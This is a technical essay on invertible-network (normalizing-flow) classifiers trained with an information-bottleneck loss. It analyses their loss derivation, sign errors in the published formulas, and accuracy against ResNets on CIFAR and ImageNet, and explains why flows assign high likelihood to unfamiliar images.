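The gradients show what is missing at this setting. When the model trains on an image with label y, gradient descent moves the mean of class k in proportion to

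[β × 1(k = y) − (β − 1) q(k | x)] × (z − μₖ)

where 1(k = y) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. For a wrong class, only −(β − 1) q(k | x) (z − μₖ) is left. This pushes the mean away from the image if β is above 1, pulls it closer if β is below 1, and vanishes at exactly β = 1.

With the cat mean again at −2 and the dog mean at +2, an ambiguous photograph of a dog might lie at z = 0, where both classes have probability 0.5.

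| β | Effect on the dog mean | Effect on the cat mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | pull of 1 towards the image | pull of 1 towards the image |
| 1 | pull of 2 towards the image | none |
| 11 | pull of 12 towards the image | push of 10 away from the image |

At β = 0 the labels have no effect, and both means move towards the image. At β = 1 the dog mean moves towards the image and the cat mean stays still. The cat mean moves away from the image only when β is above 1.

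Without repulsion, each mean settles at the average latent position of its own class. Hardly anything then keeps the means apart, since merging all the classes adds at most log C to the loss, though nothing here forces them to coincide either. Ardizzone and colleagues report that the means do collapse, and that the model then generates fairly generic images regardless of the class requested. A variant with the means confined to a sphere of radius √D classified far better, which is consistent with the success Izmailov and colleagues had with widely spaced fixed means.

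With a large β, the means have the opposite problem and drift apart. A hard label sets the target probability of the correct class to 1, which the model can only approach by moving the Gaussians further and further apart. The region between distant clusters has very low density and therefore high L_X, so an image that starts in the wrong cluster has trouble moving to the right one.

Label smoothing fixes this by softening the target. Ardizzone and colleagues chose a smoothing of 0.05. With ten classes, the usual formula then sets the target at 0.955 for the correct class and 0.005 for each of the others. The ideal log-odds between the correct class and any wrong one are log(0.955 / 0.005), or about 5.3. An image at its own class mean reaches this value when the other mean is about 3.2 standard deviations away, so moving the means further apart no longer helps. Mackowiak and colleagues used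 the same smoothing on ImageNet.

### Converting between β and γ

L_X grows with the number of pixel values and L_Y does not, so a useful β for small images would be too low for large ones. Ardizzone and colleagues therefore define γ = β / D and train on

2 / (1 + γ) × [L_X / D − γ L_Y]

The factor in front keeps the loss roughly the same size for any γ, so the learning rate doesn't need to change. (The early version writes β̃ instead of γ.) As γ goes to 0, the model becomes a plain flow with a mixture in latent space, and as γ goes to infinity, only classification matters.

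Mackowiak and colleagues also call their weight β, but say that it differs from the β of the information bottleneck by a constant factor. Their reported losses indicate the factor. L_X rises by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, whenever the density score rises by one bit per dimension, so they must have divided L_X by D. Their β is therefore on the same scale as γ.

| Training | D | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
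| Class-conditional maximum likelihood on CIFAR | 3,072 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| Reweighted loss of Fetaya and colleagues on CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,073 | about 1 |
| Range of IB-INN models in the early version | 3,072 | 61 to 153,600 | 0.02 to 50 |
| ImageNet model labelled "β = 1" | 150,528 | about 150,500 | 1 |

So the ImageNet model labelled "β = 1" is very far from class-conditional maximum likelihood. Even the lowest nonzero setting in the CIFAR experiments has a β of 61, well into the range where the means repel each other.

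Dividing by D corrects for image size but not for task difficulty. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best balance was at a lower γ than on CIFAR-10. Ardizzone and colleagues attribute this to the higher classification loss on the harder task, which gives the label term more influence at the same γ.

### How much noise

The derivation requires the noise, but the noise's size does not appear in the loss. In the early version, Ardizzone and colleagues treated the noise as smaller than the computer's rounding error. They added only the usual dequantization noise and counted it as part of the data. The later version explicitly adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.001. A reviewer had asked whether the size of the noise affects the balance between density and classification.

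To test the effect of the noise level σ, they trained 25 models with σ between 0.0001 and 1, all at γ = 0.2. When σ was below about a quarter of the gap between neighbouring pixel values, it affected neither the losses nor the performance. Even noise fifty times smaller than the gap did no harm, though one might expect very small noise to let the model put density spikes on the pixel values. They caution that a more powerful or less constrained model might behave differently. For larger σ, the approximation to the cross-information broke down, as expected, because its derivation treats the flow as linear across the noise.

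They also derive a bound, exp(−Δ² / 2σ²), on how much the overlap of neighbouring noise clouds can distort the estimated probability of an image. Here Δ is the gap between pixel values, so the bound is about 0.0003 if the gap is four times σ. But the bound limits only the absolute error. At 3.5 bits per dimension, a typical CIFAR image has a probability of around 10⁻³²⁰⁰, so an error far below 0.0003 could still be much larger than the probability itself. The 25 trained models are better evidence that the noise is harmless.

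Mackowiak and colleagues used uniform noise as wide as the gap. The log-determinant is the same, because a linear map changes the entropy of any noise by log |det J|, and only the constant differs. But with noise this wide, the result depends more on the flow being nearly linear.

### The sign of the practical loss

To compute the loss, let aₖ = log p(k) − ½‖z − μₖ‖² for each class k. Apart from a constant, log q(z) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(aₖ) over all classes, which programming libraries call logsumexp. The two parts of the loss are therefore

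L_X = −logsumexp(a) − log |det J|

L_Y = a_y − logsumexp(a) − log p(y)

The formula for L_X in the appendix of Ardizzone and colleagues has logsumexp(−a) where it should have −logsumexp(a), which is not equivalent. The expression for log q(z) just above it is correct. With the cat and dog means at −2 and +2 and an image exactly on the dog mean, −logsumexp(a) is 0.69 and logsumexp(−a) is 8.69. The printed version depends almost entirely on the farthest mean instead of the nearest, so training on it would pull the farthest mean towards each image and draw the classes together.

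Mackowiak and colleagues print the same sign error in L_X and also move a factor of ½ outside the logsumexp, which changes the result. The distances in their L_Y also have the wrong sign, so the farthest class gets the highest probability. The dog at the dog mean would get a probability of 0.0003 of being a dog, instead of 0.9997.

The ImageNet experiments can't have used this L_Y as printed. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, yet the reported test values run from 7.87 for an ordinary ResNet to 8.52 for the flow with the lowest classification weight. The ResNet's 7.87 is log 1000 (6.91) plus 0.96, which is a plausible average of −log p(y | x) for a ResNet. So the experiments probably used a correctly signed posterior with a constant added. Ardizzone and colleagues have released the code for their CIFAR experiments, but anyone implementing the loss from either paper is safer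 deriving it from log q(z).

### Does the flow compress anything?

The information bottleneck is supposed to make a representation drop what it doesn't need. Here Z and the noisy image X′ determine each other exactly, and an invertible change of variables leaves mutual information unchanged. It follows that

I(X, Z) = I(X, X + ε)

I(Y, Z) = I(Y, X + ε)

The right-hand side of each equation depends only on the images, the labels and the noise, not on the network's weights. Tishby's objective, computed with the true densities, therefore has the same value for every flow, so minimising it could not train the network. The proof of Proposition 2 already uses the equality for X.

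All that training can change is the gap between cross-information and mutual information. With the class frequencies known and the noise small, the loss splits into

L = constant + KL(image density) + β × KL(class posterior)

KL(image density) is the divergence of the model's density q(x′) from the true density of noisy images, and KL(class posterior) is the average divergence of q(y | x′) from the true class probabilities. The IB-INN loss is thus a weighted sum of these two divergences.

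This changes what β does. In the example of animals and backgrounds, different values of β favour different representations even when nothing limits the network. In the IB-INN, a perfect model makes both errors zero, so the same model is optimal for every positive β. β matters only because real models are imperfect, as in the trade-off Bishop and Lasserre described.

In 2020, a reviewer of Ardizzone and colleagues' paper pointed out that the mutual information between an image and its noisy copy "isn't something model dependent". The reviewer added that only the switch to cross-information gives the model any control. The reviewer also suspected that a tighter bottleneck would make generated images much worse, but the way the loss splits implies the opposite, because lowering CI(X, Z) means fitting the image density better. This matches the experiments, in which generated images got worse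 as γ rose and the bottleneck term lost influence.

The same reviewer suggested adding the noise in latent space instead. The true I(X, Z) would then depend on the weights, because the network could shrink some directions until the noise obscured them. This would be a bottleneck in the original sense, though the reviewer expected it might invalidate Proposition 2.

One reply to the charge that the name is misleading uses the "usable" information, also called V-information, that Xu and co-authors defined in 2020. The reviewer identified the cross-information version of the objective with this quantity. Shannon's measure doesn't account for the limits of whoever has to read the data. A message encrypted with a public key fully determines the plain text, but a reader without the private key can learn practically nothing from it. Usable information therefore measures only how much the best predictor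 from a limited family can learn. L_Y equals usable information if the trained model is the best in its family, and otherwise is smaller.

This is a good defence for the label. Raw pixels and latent vectors contain the same information about the class, but training makes that information usable by the nearest-mean rule, which works in the latent space of a trained flow and would do badly on pixels. Another reviewer wanted a measure that at least roughly obeys the data processing inequality, the rule that processing never creates information. But a measure that obeyed this rule exactly would have the same value for every invertible network, so it could not reflect the improvement from training.

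The defence is weaker for the image. Ardizzone and colleagues argue that a flow which has learned the general properties of images no longer has to encode those properties in Z. In this sense, a lower CI(X, Z) means that the flow assigns images a higher likelihood. But Z still has D coordinates, and running the flow backwards recovers every pixel of the noisy image, including the background.

Mackowiak and colleagues call the information bottleneck the ideal loss for robust classification and say that minimising I(X, Z) produces robust and efficient representations. That argument applies to networks that discard irrelevant detail, and a flow cannot discard any. Any gain in reliability from the IB-INN has to come from how well it models image density and class probabilities.

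## How close do they come to ordinary classifiers in accuracy?

On CIFAR-10, the IB-INN with γ = 1 mislabels 10.27% of test images, while a comparable ResNet, a standard discriminative image network, mislabels 6.51%. Ardizzone and colleagues got an error of 61.75% when they trained the same flow by class-conditional maximum likelihood, so the information bottleneck loss closes most of the gap. The remaining gap depends on how hard the images are to classify and how good the density model needs to be.

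### CIFAR-10

Ardizzone and colleagues designed the comparison so that the models would differ in little besides their loss and invertibility. All the models had the same number of parameters and trained for 450 passes over the training images. The flow has 58 ordinary coupling blocks in three groups, each at a lower resolution than the one before, and the ResNet has a residual block wherever the flow has a coupling block.

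Another baseline is the invertible network trained as an ordinary softmax classifier, following a design called i-RevNet. It turns the network's output into class scores and ignores density, which helps to separate the accuracy lost to invertibility from the accuracy lost to modelling images. A further baseline is a ResNet trained with the variational information bottleneck of Alemi and co-authors.

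| Model | CIFAR-10 error | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, density loss only (γ = 0) | – | 4.80 |
| Flow, class-conditional maximum likelihood | 61.75% | 4.81 |
| The same, with class means fixed on a sphere | 40.04% | 4.83 |
| IB-INN, γ = 1 | 10.27% | 5.25 |
| Flow, classification loss only (γ → ∞) | 8.72% | 17.27 |
| Invertible softmax network | 9.22% | no density |
| ResNet with variational bottleneck | 6.83% | no density |
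| ResNet | 6.51% | no density |

Moving from maximum likelihood to γ = 1 cuts the error to a sixth but adds 0.44 bits per dimension, or about 1,350 bits per image. Ardizzone and colleagues describe γ = 1 as a 10% loss on each measure relative to the two extremes. That is right for density (5.25 against 4.80 bits per dimension), but the error is 18% higher than with the classification loss alone, though the difference is only 1.55 percentage points.

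The gap to the ResNet is 3.76 points, or 376 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images. More than half of it, 2.21 points, is still there when the flow trains on classification alone, so the density term can't be responsible for that part. The invertible softmax network is discriminative in every respect and still makes about 40% more errors than the ResNet. This supports the suspicion of Izmailov and colleagues that invertible architectures are weaker classifiers. Picking the nearest class mean doesn't seem to hurt, since the flow trained only to classify did slightly better than the softmax version. (Ardizzone and colleagues give one figure per model and no spread across training runs, so a difference of half a point may be chance.)

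The loss alone doesn't explain the 10.27% error either. The reweighted loss of Fetaya and colleagues corresponds to γ ≈ 1, and their Glow model reached an error of 16.8% at 3.54 bits per dimension. With almost the same weighting, the IB-INN makes far fewer errors, but its density score is 1.7 bits per dimension worse. That gap is very large, even though the scores are only roughly comparable because the groups treated the pixels differently. The architecture is the likely cause. Glow was built for density modelling, whereas the IB-INN's layout comes from a classifier. Even without any classification loss, the IB-INN scores 4.80, far worse than Glow's published 3.35.

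Maximum-likelihood training can achieve lower error than the maximum-likelihood rows in the table show. FlowGMM, which Izmailov and colleagues trained without a classification term, had an error of 11.56% with all the labels, close to the IB-INN's. The fixed-mean flow in the table had an error of 40.04%, although both models kept their class means fixed and far apart. Some of the improvement that Ardizzone and colleagues measured may therefore come from a weak baseline.

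The CIFAR results compare flows with ordinary networks of the same size, such as their ResNet, and the best classifiers were well ahead of both. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) lists an accuracy of 99.50% on CIFAR-10 for the best discriminative model at the time, a large vision transformer.

### CIFAR-100

With the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, the differences between the models are larger.

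| Model | CIFAR-100 error | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, density loss only (γ = 0) | – | 4.82 |
| Flow, class-conditional maximum likelihood | 97.92% | 4.82 |
| The same, with class means fixed on a sphere | 69.28% | 5.07 |
| IB-INN, γ = 0.1 | 42.57% | 4.94 |
| Flow, classification loss only (γ → ∞) | 33.78% | 18.44 |
| Invertible softmax network | 37.54% | no density |
| ResNet | 29.27% | no density |

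On CIFAR-100, a flow trained with maximum likelihood classifies 2.08% of the images correctly, while guessing would get 1%. The IB-INN at γ = 0.1 reaches 57.43%, and its likelihood is only 0.12 bits per dimension worse. The ResNet reaches 70.73%, which is 13.3 points higher than the IB-INN. The IB-INN makes 45% more errors than the ResNet, a smaller relative gap than the 58% on CIFAR-10, because the ResNet also has more trouble with CIFAR-100.

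Ardizzone and colleagues conclude that the IB-INN reaches "almost the same classification accuracy as standard feed-forward methods" on both data sets. This is generous but defensible for CIFAR-10, where the IB-INN reaches 89.73% and the ResNet 93.49%. It doesn't hold at all for the balanced model on CIFAR-100. The flow trained only to classify comes within 4.5 points of the ResNet there, but it scores 18.44 bits per dimension, and any score above 8 is worse than having no model of the images.

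A better compromise may exist between γ = 0.1 and γ = 1. Between the two extremes, Ardizzone and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-100 only at γ = 0.1, 1 and 10, and those at 1 and 10 behaved almost like the one trained purely to classify. Most of the change from a decent density model to a decent classifier must therefore happen between 0.1 and 1.

### Rebuilding ResNet-50 as a flow

Mackowiak and colleagues presented their ImageNet classifier at the CVPR conference in 2021. ImageNet photographs cropped to 224 × 224 pixels have 150,528 values each, 49 times as many as a CIFAR image. Testing every design choice at this scale would have taken too much computation, so they copied the design of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, wherever they could do so and keep the network invertible.

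The two kinds of block are similar enough for this to work. A residual block adds the output of a small subnetwork to a copy of its input, while a coupling block uses such an output to scale and shift half of its input. Mackowiak and colleagues gave the coupling blocks the ResNet's subnetworks, with one extra layer at the end. After each coupling, they added a learned scale and shift for every channel, then a random rotation that mixes the channels so the next block splits them differently. The rotation stays fixed during training, and it adds nothing to the log-determinant because it doesn't change volumes.

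A flow can't choose how many channels it has. It must keep all 150,528 values, so each time the width and height halve, the number of channels has to quadruple:

| Feature map size | Channels in the flow | Channels in ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 12 | 64 |
| 56 × 56 (first main stage) | 48 | 256 |
| 28 × 28 | 192 | 512 |
| 14 × 14 | 768 | 1,024 |
| 7 × 7 | 3,072 | 2,048 |

In the early stages, the flow can therefore hold far fewer features at each position than the ResNet. The subnetworks have an extra layer to compensate.

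Shrinking the feature maps also requires new components. A ResNet uses strided convolutions, which halve the width and height by moving a learned filter two pixels at a time. Earlier flows used fixed operations, such as moving neighbouring pixels into separate channels in a checkerboard pattern. Mackowiak and colleagues put this rearrangement inside a coupling block. The subnetwork can then apply a strided convolution to one half of the channels, producing an output of the right size to scale and shift the other half after it has been rearranged. They chose this downsampling coupling block mainly to stay close to the ResNet, and didn't rigorously test how much it helps.

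The flow uses a Haar wavelet transform where the ResNet has an early max-pooling layer. For a 2 × 2 patch with 5 and 3 in the top row and 1 and 3 in the bottom row, max-pooling keeps only the 5. The Haar transform computes the sum (12), the left column minus the right (0), the top row minus the bottom (4) and one diagonal minus the other (4), up to a scaling factor. The patch can be recovered exactly from these four numbers.

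At the end, a ResNet averages each 7 × 7 feature map to a single number. The flow instead applies a discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the 49 values as the strengths of 49 wave patterns. The strength of the flattest pattern gives the average, as in the ResNet, and the other 48 record where in the map the values were high or low. With 3,072 feature maps, this produces a latent vector of 3,072 × 49 = 150,528 values.

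The class means then become a problem. A thousand means with 150,528 entries each would need about 150 million parameters, more than the rest of the network, and would invite overfitting. Mackowiak and colleagues learn the 3,072 entries that correspond to averages freely for each class. The other 147,456 entries of each mean are a weighted sum of 128 prototype vectors that all classes share:

μ_rest(y) = Σₖ α(y, k) × μₖ, with k from 1 to 128

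This low-rank form reduces the total to about 22 million. The classes can be told apart mostly by their averages, but setting the remaining entries to zero lowered accuracy by several percentage points.

### What it costs to run

| | Flow | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the blocks | 55.4 million | 23.5 million |
| All parameters | 77.5 million | 25.6 million |
| Computation per forward pass | 9.08 GFLOPs | 4.07 GFLOPs |

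(A GFLOP is a billion arithmetic operations. Here, a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as one.) Mackowiak and colleagues put the flow's overhead at about a factor of two. This is fair for computation, but the flow has three times as many parameters as the ResNet when the class means are included. The two models had equal parameter counts on CIFAR. On ImageNet the flow is bigger, so its accuracy looks somewhat better than it would against a ResNet with equal parameters and computation.

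### Accuracy and density on ImageNet

Mackowiak and colleagues trained one model for each of several values of β, which in their work is on the same scale as γ. They measured the accuracy of these models and the ResNet on the ImageNet validation set by combining predictions from ten crops of each image.

| β | Accuracy | Points behind ResNet-50 | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (density loss only) | – | – | 2.59 |
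| 1 | 67.30% | 10.10 | 4.34 |
| 2 | 71.73% | 5.67 | 6.14 |
| 4 | 73.69% | 3.71 | 8.72 |
| 8 | 74.59% | 2.81 | 12.35 |
| 16 | 75.54% | 1.86 | 17.43 |
| 32 | 76.18% | 1.22 | 22.68 |
| ∞ (classification loss only) | 76.27% | 1.13 | 47.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.40% | 0 | no density |

A flow that classifies 76% of ImageNet images correctly was a real advance, because earlier deep generative classifiers had not gone beyond small images. Mackowiak and colleagues describe it as nearly on par with a ResNet "when tuned for discriminative performance". That condition matters a great deal, because near-parity begins around β = 16 or 32, where the density score is 17 to 23 bits per dimension (lower is better). Every model with β of 4 or more scores above 8, a threshold that should be very easy to beat. The most accurate model that does beat it has β = 2 and reaches 71.73%.

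The accuracy gained per added bit also falls quickly as β increases. Going from β = 1 to β = 2 raises accuracy by 4.43 points and adds 1.80 bits per dimension. Going from 16 to 32 raises accuracy by 0.64 points and adds 5.25 bits. Dropping the density loss altogether after that raises accuracy by only 0.09 points, or 45 images out of 50,000, and adds 24 bits.

The densities can still be useful when the average score is bad. Detecting an unfamiliar image only requires that it rank below (or otherwise apart from) familiar ones, and a model could get the absolute densities badly wrong and still rank images well. The detection experiments test whether these models do. But at β = ∞ nothing in training pushes the density to be meaningful, so that model is a generative classifier only in form.

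Each gap in accuracy between the ResNet and the balanced flow has two parts. The drop from the ResNet to the flow trained only to classify comes mostly from the architecture. The further drop to the balanced flow comes from having to model the images as well.

| Balanced model | Lost through the architecture | Lost through density modelling | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, γ = 1 | 2.21 points | 1.55 points | 3.76 points |
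| CIFAR-100, γ = 0.1 | 4.51 points | 8.79 points | 13.30 points |
| ImageNet, β = 2 | 1.13 points | 4.54 points | 5.67 points |
| ImageNet, β = 1 | 1.13 points | 8.97 points | 10.10 points |

On CIFAR-10, the architecture accounts for more of the accuracy gap than density modelling does, but with a hundred or a thousand classes, density modelling accounts for more. The architecture's share on ImageNet would probably be larger if the flow had no more parameters than the ResNet. The classification loss also harms density modelling more on ImageNet. At a weight of 1, it raises the density score (lower is better) by 68%, compared with 9% on CIFAR-10. In that sense, the favourable trade-off on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to harder data.

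One reason for the conflict may be that the two tasks need different parts of the image. Mackowiak and colleagues measured how strongly the features at the centre of the last feature map respond to each input pixel. For β of 4 or less, the response fell to half its peak within a window only 64 pixels wide, although the network could in principle use the whole image. For larger β, the window widened and came to resemble a ResNet's. They suggest that local detail matters more for the likelihood than long-range structure does. This makes sense, because the pixel beside a given pixel is usually the best clue to its colour, whereas recognising a dog may require seeing its head, legs and outline together.

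The trade-off may also be specific to these networks. Zimmermann and colleagues reached 95.04% on CIFAR-10 at 3.11 bits per dimension with a diffusion-type model, better than the IB-INN on both measures. Their comparison table needs careful reading because it lists the ImageNet result for β = 1 (67.30% and 4.34) among the CIFAR-10 results.

### Flows on ImageNet pixels after 2021

All these IB-INN figures date from 2020 and 2021, and flows have since become much better density models. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, introduced TARFlow, which cuts the image into patches and transforms each patch by an amount that depends on the patches before it. Successive blocks run through the patches in opposite directions. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels it scored 2.99 bits per dimension, where Glow had scored 3.81 and Flow++ 3.69. (The 2.59 of the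 2021 flow at β = 0 isn't a better result, because it comes from larger images, in which neighbouring pixels are more alike and easier to predict.)

TARFlow also gives some reason to think that coupling blocks made the older flows weak. Zhai and colleagues trained a version of their model with coupling instead of the patch-by-patch scheme, using a similar amount of compute. Its Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, was 20.4, compared with 5.7 for TARFlow (lower is better). The result is relevant to the IB-INN, which consists entirely of coupling blocks, but it concerns image quality, not classification.

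Zhai and colleagues report density scores and image quality, but no classification accuracy. TARFlow is also awkward to use as a classifier, because it takes the class as an input to the network, so applying Bayes' rule exactly would take a thousand passes per image. Chen and colleagues avoided this with their one-step approximation. Their best accuracy at 64 × 64 pixels was 57.02%, with help from a pretrained vision network. This is ten points below the 2021 flow at β = 1, but the results are hard to compare because Chen and colleagues used much smaller images and no classification loss.

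No one appears to have trained a TARFlow-style model on ImageNet pixels with the information-bottleneck loss. A stronger density model might still describe images well after losing a bit or two per dimension, which the coupling flow at β = 4 could not. The classification loss could also damage the density just as badly in the newer architecture. For now, the 2021 models remain the main evidence on how accurate a flow classifier can be at this scale.

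## Why does a flow rate unfamiliar images as probable?

A flow classifier can detect unfamiliar images only if it gives them a low density. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that plain flows can give unfamiliar images higher densities than their own training images. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, and it gave higher densities to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Researchers now call this the likelihood paradox.

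| Training data | Test images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST (items of clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST digits) |

The scores are in bits per dimension, so lower means more probable. The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is about 3,300 bits per image. Densities are higher throughout SVHN, a set of house numbers, so a few odd images can't explain the gap. Glow also assigned higher densities to SVHN after training on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. After training on ImageNet, it assigned much higher densities to SVHN than to ImageNet, and slightly higher densities to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The autoregressive PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder (which only approximates the likelihood) showed the same pattern.

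The paradox depends on which dataset the flow is trained on. A flow trained on the house numbers in SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 images a lower density. Kirichenko and colleagues tested both directions, using density as the detection score. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 had a ROC-AUC of 5.5% against SVHN, so in almost every pair of one CIFAR-10 image and one SVHN image, it gave the SVHN image the higher density. Glow trained on SVHN reached 99.1% against CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 flow scored 52.9% against CelebA, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

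The determinant does not fully explain why flows give the house numbers in SVHN a higher likelihood. When Nalisnick and colleagues split the log-density into its two terms, the house numbers had slightly lower values of log p(z), as one would hope, but much higher values of log |det J|. They then trained a version of Glow whose blocks only shift values and never rescale them by an amount that depends on the image. Its determinant is the same for every image, yet it still gave a higher likelihood to the house numbers. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows didn't help, and neither would stopping the training early, since the house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout.

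### Same mean, smaller spread

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result for the constant-determinant flow with a second-order approximation. They replace log p(x) by a parabola around a point x₀, and assume that both data sets have their mean there. The first-order terms then cancel, leaving

average log p (outside) − average log p (training) ≈ ½ Tr[H (Σ_outside − Σ_training)]

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x₀ and each Σ is a covariance matrix. If log p is shaped like a dome over x₀, its second derivatives are negative, and the data set that spreads less has the higher average.

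For the constant-determinant flow with a Gaussian latent space, and with correlations between pixels ignored, the right-hand side becomes

1/(2σ²) × Σ_c α_c² × (training variance − outside variance in colour channel c)

Here σ² is the variance of the latent Gaussian, and α_c depends on the network's weights. Because α_c is squared, the weights can't change the sign. SVHN has lower pixel variance than CIFAR-10 in all three colour channels, by about 20%, 11% and 21%. The approximation therefore predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the flow has learned.

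This account also correctly predicts the asymmetry and the ImageNet results, since ImageNet has the largest variance of these data sets. In a more direct test, shrinking the variance by pulling all pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, as predicted. At the extreme, a uniformly grey image scored 0.59 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 flow, while random noise scored 15.8.

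Pixel variance alone is probably too weak to produce a gap this large. If a model treated all pixel values as independent Gaussians with the variances of CIFAR-10, the lower variances of SVHN would account for about 0.13 bits per dimension, while the gap for the ordinary Glow is 1.08. The rest must come from something this approximation leaves out, and the relations between neighbouring pixels are the natural candidate.

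### Predicting a pixel from its neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues looked at what the individual coupling blocks learn. One can rewrite a block's output for the half it changes, x₂ × exp(s) + t, as

y₂ = (x₂ − prediction) × exp(s), with prediction = −t × exp(−s)

The block in effect predicts x₂ from x₁, subtracts the prediction and magnifies the error. More magnification raises the log-determinant, but the Gaussian assigns low density to latent values far from zero, so magnification raises the likelihood only where the error is small. If the typical error is 0.1, the block can multiply it by 10 and still output values around 1, which adds log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, to the log-determinant for that pixel value. An error of 0.01 allows a factor of 100, which adds 6.6 bits.

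An image therefore has a high likelihood whenever the blocks can predict its hidden pixels, whatever it depicts. With the usual checkerboard pattern, every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and neighbouring pixels in almost any photograph have similar colours. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small Real NVP with two blocks on clothing and tested it on handwritten digits. It predicted the hidden pixels of the digits well. The scale s was largest in backgrounds and other big patches of a single colour. Later blocks, which use a channel-wise pattern, can also predict hidden values from close visible neighbours, because the channels are subsampled copies of the same image.

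Another experiment replaced the checkerboard with horizontal masks, to test what happens when hidden pixels have no visible neighbours. The first block changes the bottom half of the image using the top half, the second changes the top half using the bottom half, and later blocks continue to alternate. In a flow trained on clothing, the first block predicted the bottom half poorly, but the second and third blocks reconstructed their hidden halves almost perfectly, even for digits. The original bottom half of an unfamiliar digit doesn't contain enough information to predict the top that precisely, so the first block must have encoded information about the top in the bottom half, where the second block could use it.

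In a toy version of this, suppose the bottom value is always a multiple of ten. If the top is 7 and the bottom is 40, the first block can add them to get 47, and the second block can then recover the 7 from the last digit. This works regardless of what the image shows. Kirichenko and colleagues call it coupling layer co-adaptation, and suspect that it also occurs with ordinary masks, where it is harder to see.

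The latent space supports this. Displaying a digit's latent vector as an image showed the digit's edges, which became clear after averaging over 40 draws of the dequantization noise. Another experiment used a flow trained on faces. It randomly redrew the latent coordinates corresponding to a 10 × 10 square in the middle of an image, then ran the flow backwards. The surroundings came back almost unchanged, and a face appeared in the square, even when the original image was a house number. The flow had learned something about faces, but this had little effect on the likelihood.

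If the explanation is right, making neighbours less useful should improve detection. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this in two ways:

- **Masks.** Flows with horizontal masks still rated digits above clothing on average, but by less. With a cyclic mask, in which information about one quarter of the image has to pass through several blocks before it can help to predict that quarter, clothing came out ahead of digits. For flows trained on faces, house numbers stayed slightly ahead.
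- **Narrower subnetworks.** They forced the subnetworks that compute s and t to pass everything through a few numbers. With widths of 100, 50 and 10, the flow rated clothing above digits, and the separation was much cleaner at 50 and 10. For faces against house numbers, the ranking improved without reversing.

These fixes are partial, but narrowing the subnetworks lowered the likelihood of the digits without changing that of the clothing.

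Lack of capacity does not explain the failure. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows to raise the likelihood of one data set and lower that of another, the likelihoods of the two sets separated completely. But the training did not generalize to other data. A flow trained this way to assign low likelihood to faces still gave house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

They also trained flows on features from EfficientNet, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, instead of on pixels. ROC-AUC was then close to 100% for every pair of data sets except CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where it was 73%. The features have 1,792 dimensions and the images 3,072, so lower dimension is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement. A more likely reason is that the features encode what an image shows, so smooth patches of colour no longer raise its likelihood.

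Coupling blocks can't fully explain the paradox, since PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder show it too and have no coupling blocks. Much the same reasoning applies to PixelCNN, though, because it predicts each pixel from earlier ones. In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) report the paradox in speech synthesis, for flows that move a point gradually from noise to data along a learned velocity field. They likewise attribute it to a bias towards low-level structure over meaning. They add that a local fault, such as one mispronounced sound, rarely makes the total likelihood very low, because the many other dimensions outweigh it.

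### What simplicity is worth

Smooth patches of colour make an image simple as well as predictable. According to *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), simple images always get the highest likelihoods and complex ones tend to get the lowest. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, develop an explanation based on entropy, building on *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021). The average score of a model on any data set is

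average of −log p(x) = entropy of the data + KL divergence of the model from the data

The KL term should be large for unfamiliar images, because the model fits them badly. The entropy term does not depend on the model. If unfamiliar images have much lower entropy than familiar ones, the sum of the two terms can be smaller for them despite the poor fit.

The scores that Nalisnick and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of both terms. A Glow trained on SVHN scores 2.06 bits per dimension on house numbers, which we can use as an estimate of their entropy. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 scores 2.39 on the same images, so unfamiliarity adds only 0.33 bits per dimension. Simplicity lowers the score by much more: each data set's own flow needs 3.46 for CIFAR-10 and 2.06 for SVHN, a difference of 1.41. The net effect is that the CIFAR-10 flow needs about 1.1 fewer bits per dimension for house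 numbers than for CIFAR-10 images, which is the paradox. For a flow trained on clothing and tested on digits, unfamiliarity adds 0.57 and simplicity subtracts 1.70. These numbers are approximate because the flows don't fit their own data perfectly. In the reverse direction, CIFAR-10 images are both unfamiliar to the SVHN flow and more complex than house numbers, so both terms raise the score and detection is easy.

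Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding Gaussian noise to the house numbers while leaving the familiar images clean. With flows trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA, ROC-AUC rose steadily with the noise and came close to 100% once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01. If their pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is 2.5 grey levels. Noise of that strength alone has an entropy of 3.4 bits per value, so no model's average on the noisy house numbers can be much lower than the 3.46 bits per value of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The entropy account therefore predicts roughly the turning point they found.

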